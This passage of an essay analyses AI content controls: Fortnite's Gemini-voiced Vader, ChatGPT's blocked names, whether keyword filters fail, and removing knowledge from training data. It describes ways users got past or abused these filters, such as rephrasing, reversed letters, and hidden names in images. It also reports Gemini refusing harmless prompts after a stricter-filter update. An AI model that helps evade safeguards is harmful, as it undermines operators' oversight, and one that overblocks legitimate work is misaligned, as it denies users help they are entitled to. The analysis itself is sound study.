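The Phraser only read text aloud, so a visitor had to think of any insult it spoke. At KA-Worlds, a 14-year-old had to work out how to make an offensive sentence from harmless words. Gemini composes its own sentences, so in Fortnite it could do this for the player, possibly without being asked. Kotaku's collection of Vader's remarks includes "Your performance thus far suggests you are adopted", which contains no word that any operator would put on a list of banned words.

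A parent who heard the Phraser swear would probably have blamed the child at the keyboard, but when Vader insults a player after an innocent remark, the player can blame only the companies.

Operators may also want to prevent remarks that contain no offensive language. In another clip, Vader stood near an officially licensed Jeep and told a player that he saw little purpose in the vehicle. Only the advertiser could object to that remark, and a filter based on a list of swear words would not have blocked it.

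A machine that composes its own text is easier to control in one respect. At Epcot, the visitor chose the exact string that the filter would check, whereas a Fortnite player can only influence what Gemini writes, and Epic can check the result before the voice speaks it.

Epic could also respond to failures much faster than McIlroy, who as far as he remembered never heard from AT&T again about the list. But Epic depended on people reporting failures. Disney said that Epic did not store audio or transcripts of the conversations, which is good for privacy but means that Epic could not use them later to count what the filters had missed. The filters' recall is therefore as unknown as that of the list at Epcot, at least to the public.

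Epic kept the technology and told people who build their own Fortnite worlds that it would share what it had learned from Vader (Epic Games, 2025). Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) describes the resulting tool, which uses a newer Gemini model, ElevenLabs voices and "safety layers on top of the model". VGC's *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs* (2026) reported that 36 Fortnite characters had voices by July 2026 and that Epic planned to let creators use the tool in published worlds from July 30.

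With this tool, the person trying to get past the filter may be the character's creator. Epic's rules forbid creators from designing characters to bypass its restrictions, and those who do can lose their accounts. The expansion suggests that Epic thinks its controls are good enough, but the company has not published how often they fail.

### The names ChatGPT would not say

In late 2024, users noticed that certain personal names made OpenAI's ChatGPT display a message that it was unable to produce a response and end the conversation. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. The article lists five names still blocked in early December: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. OpenAI had just unblocked a sixth, David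 Mayer.

The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first came across the block on his name a few months later.

The reasons for blocking the other names are less certain. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley, a law professor, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. But Turley had not sued, and said OpenAI never contacted him. Zittrain, a Harvard professor who studies the internet, had not asked for a block. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismissed the Ars Technica explanation as speculation, and Ars Technica reporter Benj Edwards replied in the comments that the filter's origin in the Hood settlement was known.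 Edwards has good evidence about Hood, but for the others he infers a motive from a pattern.

A name filter cannot distinguish between people who share a name. As Ars Technica points out, a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* describes a theatre professor in Manchester, also called David Mayer, who had trouble with travel, payments and letters until his death in 2023 because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name as an alias. OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake, but would not say whether this was connected to the professor's case.

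People could also use the block against other users. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that if a user gave ChatGPT a picture with a blocked name hidden in it, the session would end, and the user might never learn why.

The filter was crude but quite hard to get round within ChatGPT. 404 Media found that it reacted to "David Mayer" even when users asked for the name indirectly, for example by giving the letters in reverse and telling ChatGPT to read them from right to left. Rewording the request did not help, because the filter checked the answer. However, the filter did not apply to OpenAI's service for software developers, where the models would still produce the blocked names.

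The fix created a new problem for the people concerned. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complained that he had first been defamed and then erased: "You are simply ghosted because the system made a mistake". Zittrain, quoted by the Harvard research centre he directs (Berkman Klein Center, 2024), compared the error message to the blue screen Windows shows when it crashes.

OpenAI does not seem to have replaced the filter quickly. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a campaign group, asked ChatGPT about Turley in April 2025 and still got no answer. It is unclear whether his name is still blocked.

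### From keyword filters to content controls in general

People sometimes take stories like these as proof that no company can control what an AI system says. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A keyword filter checks the form of a message.
2. People can vary the form cheaply while keeping the content.
3. Nobody can list all the variants in advance.
4. Therefore, keyword filters fail against determined users.
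5. Therefore, content controls in general fail against determined users.

The first premise is true by definition if "form" includes sounds, because a filter that compares phonemes still has no information about what the sentence means.

The second premise holds very well for English swear words, as the 38 working spellings of "cake" show. It is weaker when the user does not write the text that the filter checks. For example, people who wanted ChatGPT to say "David Mayer" freely varied their requests but still got an error.

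As for the third, the silent H alone gives "cake" infinitely many spellings. A phoneme filter reduces all of them to one entry, but there is no similar way to reduce all the sentences that mean the same thing. An operator can still add variants to the filter after users discover them. Epic's first fix took half an hour, by its own account, which left little time for others to copy the streamer. Repairs that quick may prevent most imitation, even though they come too late to stop the first person.

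The fourth step is sound if "fail" means that a user who keeps trying will usually get past the filter eventually. The filter can still be useful, because most users don't keep trying.

The fifth step does not follow from the fourth without another premise, such as that every content control checks only form, and that premise is false. A trained classifier or a language model can flag a sentence that contains no listed word. In the 2026 test by Firoozfar and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caught about three-quarters of the coded posts that relied on rephrasing. Trained refusals do not match strings either. A model trained on examples of requests it should decline also declines many requests that are worded differently.

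A defender of the argument could argue instead from the premise that people can also find ways past controls that respond to meaning. That is true, and determined users have got past the classifiers and trained refusals of leading chatbots. But logic can't establish how hard a particular control is to get past, so that has to be measured.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose that each attempt has the same chance q of getting through, whatever happened before. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

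1 − (1 − q)ⁿ,

and the average number of attempts needed is 1/q.

| Chance per attempt | Average attempts needed | Success within 5 attempts | Success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 2 | 96% | almost certain |
| 24% | 4 | 75% | almost certain |
| 1% | 100 | 5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |

The first row is the share of alternative spellings of "cake" that work under Wasser's rules. The second is roughly the share of rephrased posts that GPT-5.4 missed. The last two rows are invented examples of what a better control would achieve.

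In every row, the chance of success approaches 100% if the user never stops, which a defender of the argument from keyword filters could cite. But the argument leaves out the number of attempts, and a control that takes 1,000 attempts to beat is very different in practice from one that takes two.

Users learn from their failures, so real attempts are not independent, and later ones are more likely to succeed. The operator can also limit the number of attempts. Epic told Game File that if a player repeatedly tried to make Vader break the rules, he would leave, and the player could not recruit him again in that session. Such a limit has little effect when the second attempt usually works. But if each attempt has a 0.1% chance, a player who loses Vader after five attempts needs about 200 sessions on average to succeed.

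The more users a system has, the more likely it is that someone will get past its filter. If a million people each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, about 1,000 will succeed, and a single recording is enough to embarrass the company. Game File describes the internet on launch day as full of people testing what they could make Vader say. The same failure rate can be acceptable for swear words, where one success among so many players does little harm, but not for instructions that could help someone kill people, where one success might be too many.

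The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Vader's slurs after the patch are evidence that a control with several layers can fail repeatedly within a day, but people share clips of the failures, and nobody knows how many attempts his filters stopped. The results of Firoozfar and colleagues point the other way. Roblox also reported a large cut in the personal information getting past its filter, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that content controls in general fail, although Roblox was measuring its own product.

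Controls that respond to meaning may also depend more on individual words than their makers would like. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints about an update to Google's Gemini app in late August 2026. Users said the app refused harmless fiction and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, because it reacted to isolated words and ignored the context. The app's average rating in new reviews fell from 4.66 stars to 3.86.

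This is weak evidence because the site is anonymous and critical of AI, the users were guessing at the cause, and the low ratings may have had other causes. The article also cites a report that the filters missed explicit images, but that report dates from August 9, more than two weeks before the update. The users' guess is still plausible, because a classifier also gives weight to particular words and can overblock for much the same reason as a word list.

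### Blocking an answer and not knowing it

All the controls so far block answers that a machine could otherwise give. For example, software developers could still get OpenAI's models to write "Jonathan Turley" while ChatGPT blocked the name. A company can instead try to keep the model from learning the forbidden material, much as Texas Instruments kept rude words out of Speak & Spell by not recording them.

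This works less well when the model can infer the forbidden material from what it is allowed to learn. In an invented example, a company removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. The company's previous model scored 30%. The removal doubles the share of the test that the model fails, from 10% to 20%, but cancels only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model.

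Such a result would not be surprising, because breaking into a computer system takes much the same understanding of software as building one, and a company that wants its model to be good at programming cannot remove that understanding. McIlroy's "speak" is a closer parallel than Speak & Spell, since it could still pronounce a word that an operator had deleted from its vocabulary.

Missing knowledge has one advantage over a separate filter, because every copy of the model has the same gap. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without a filter, but they can fill the gap only by training the model further on the right material. The drawback is that the gap affects every user. A company can lift a filter for a security team that needs to test its own defences, but it cannot make the same exception for knowledge the model does not have.

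Removing knowledge would make some problems worse. Ars Technica attributes ChatGPT's false stories about people to its tendency to make up answers when it lacks information. A model that had learned even less about Brian Hood might have made up more about him.

Developers can also change what a model is inclined to say without blocking words or removing knowledge. OpenAI did this after ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins where they made no sense. According to the Slovak news article *ChatGPT dostal zákaz používať niektoré slová. Spoločnosť vysvetlila dôvod* (interez.sk), use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a "nerdy" personality whose training had rewarded answers that used creatures as metaphors.

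In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward. It also told the model not to mention goblins, trolls, pigeons and some other creatures unless the answer really required it. A word filter could not apply that exception, because it cannot judge whether an answer requires a particular word. The case was easy because no users were trying to get round the ban and OpenAI could deal with the cause of the habit as well as the words.

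Removing swear words from a model's training data is a poor way to stop it from repeating them. Vader could rebuke the streamer for her vulgarity only because Gemini recognised the words as vulgar. A model that had never encountered them might have taken them for unfamiliar names and repeated them.
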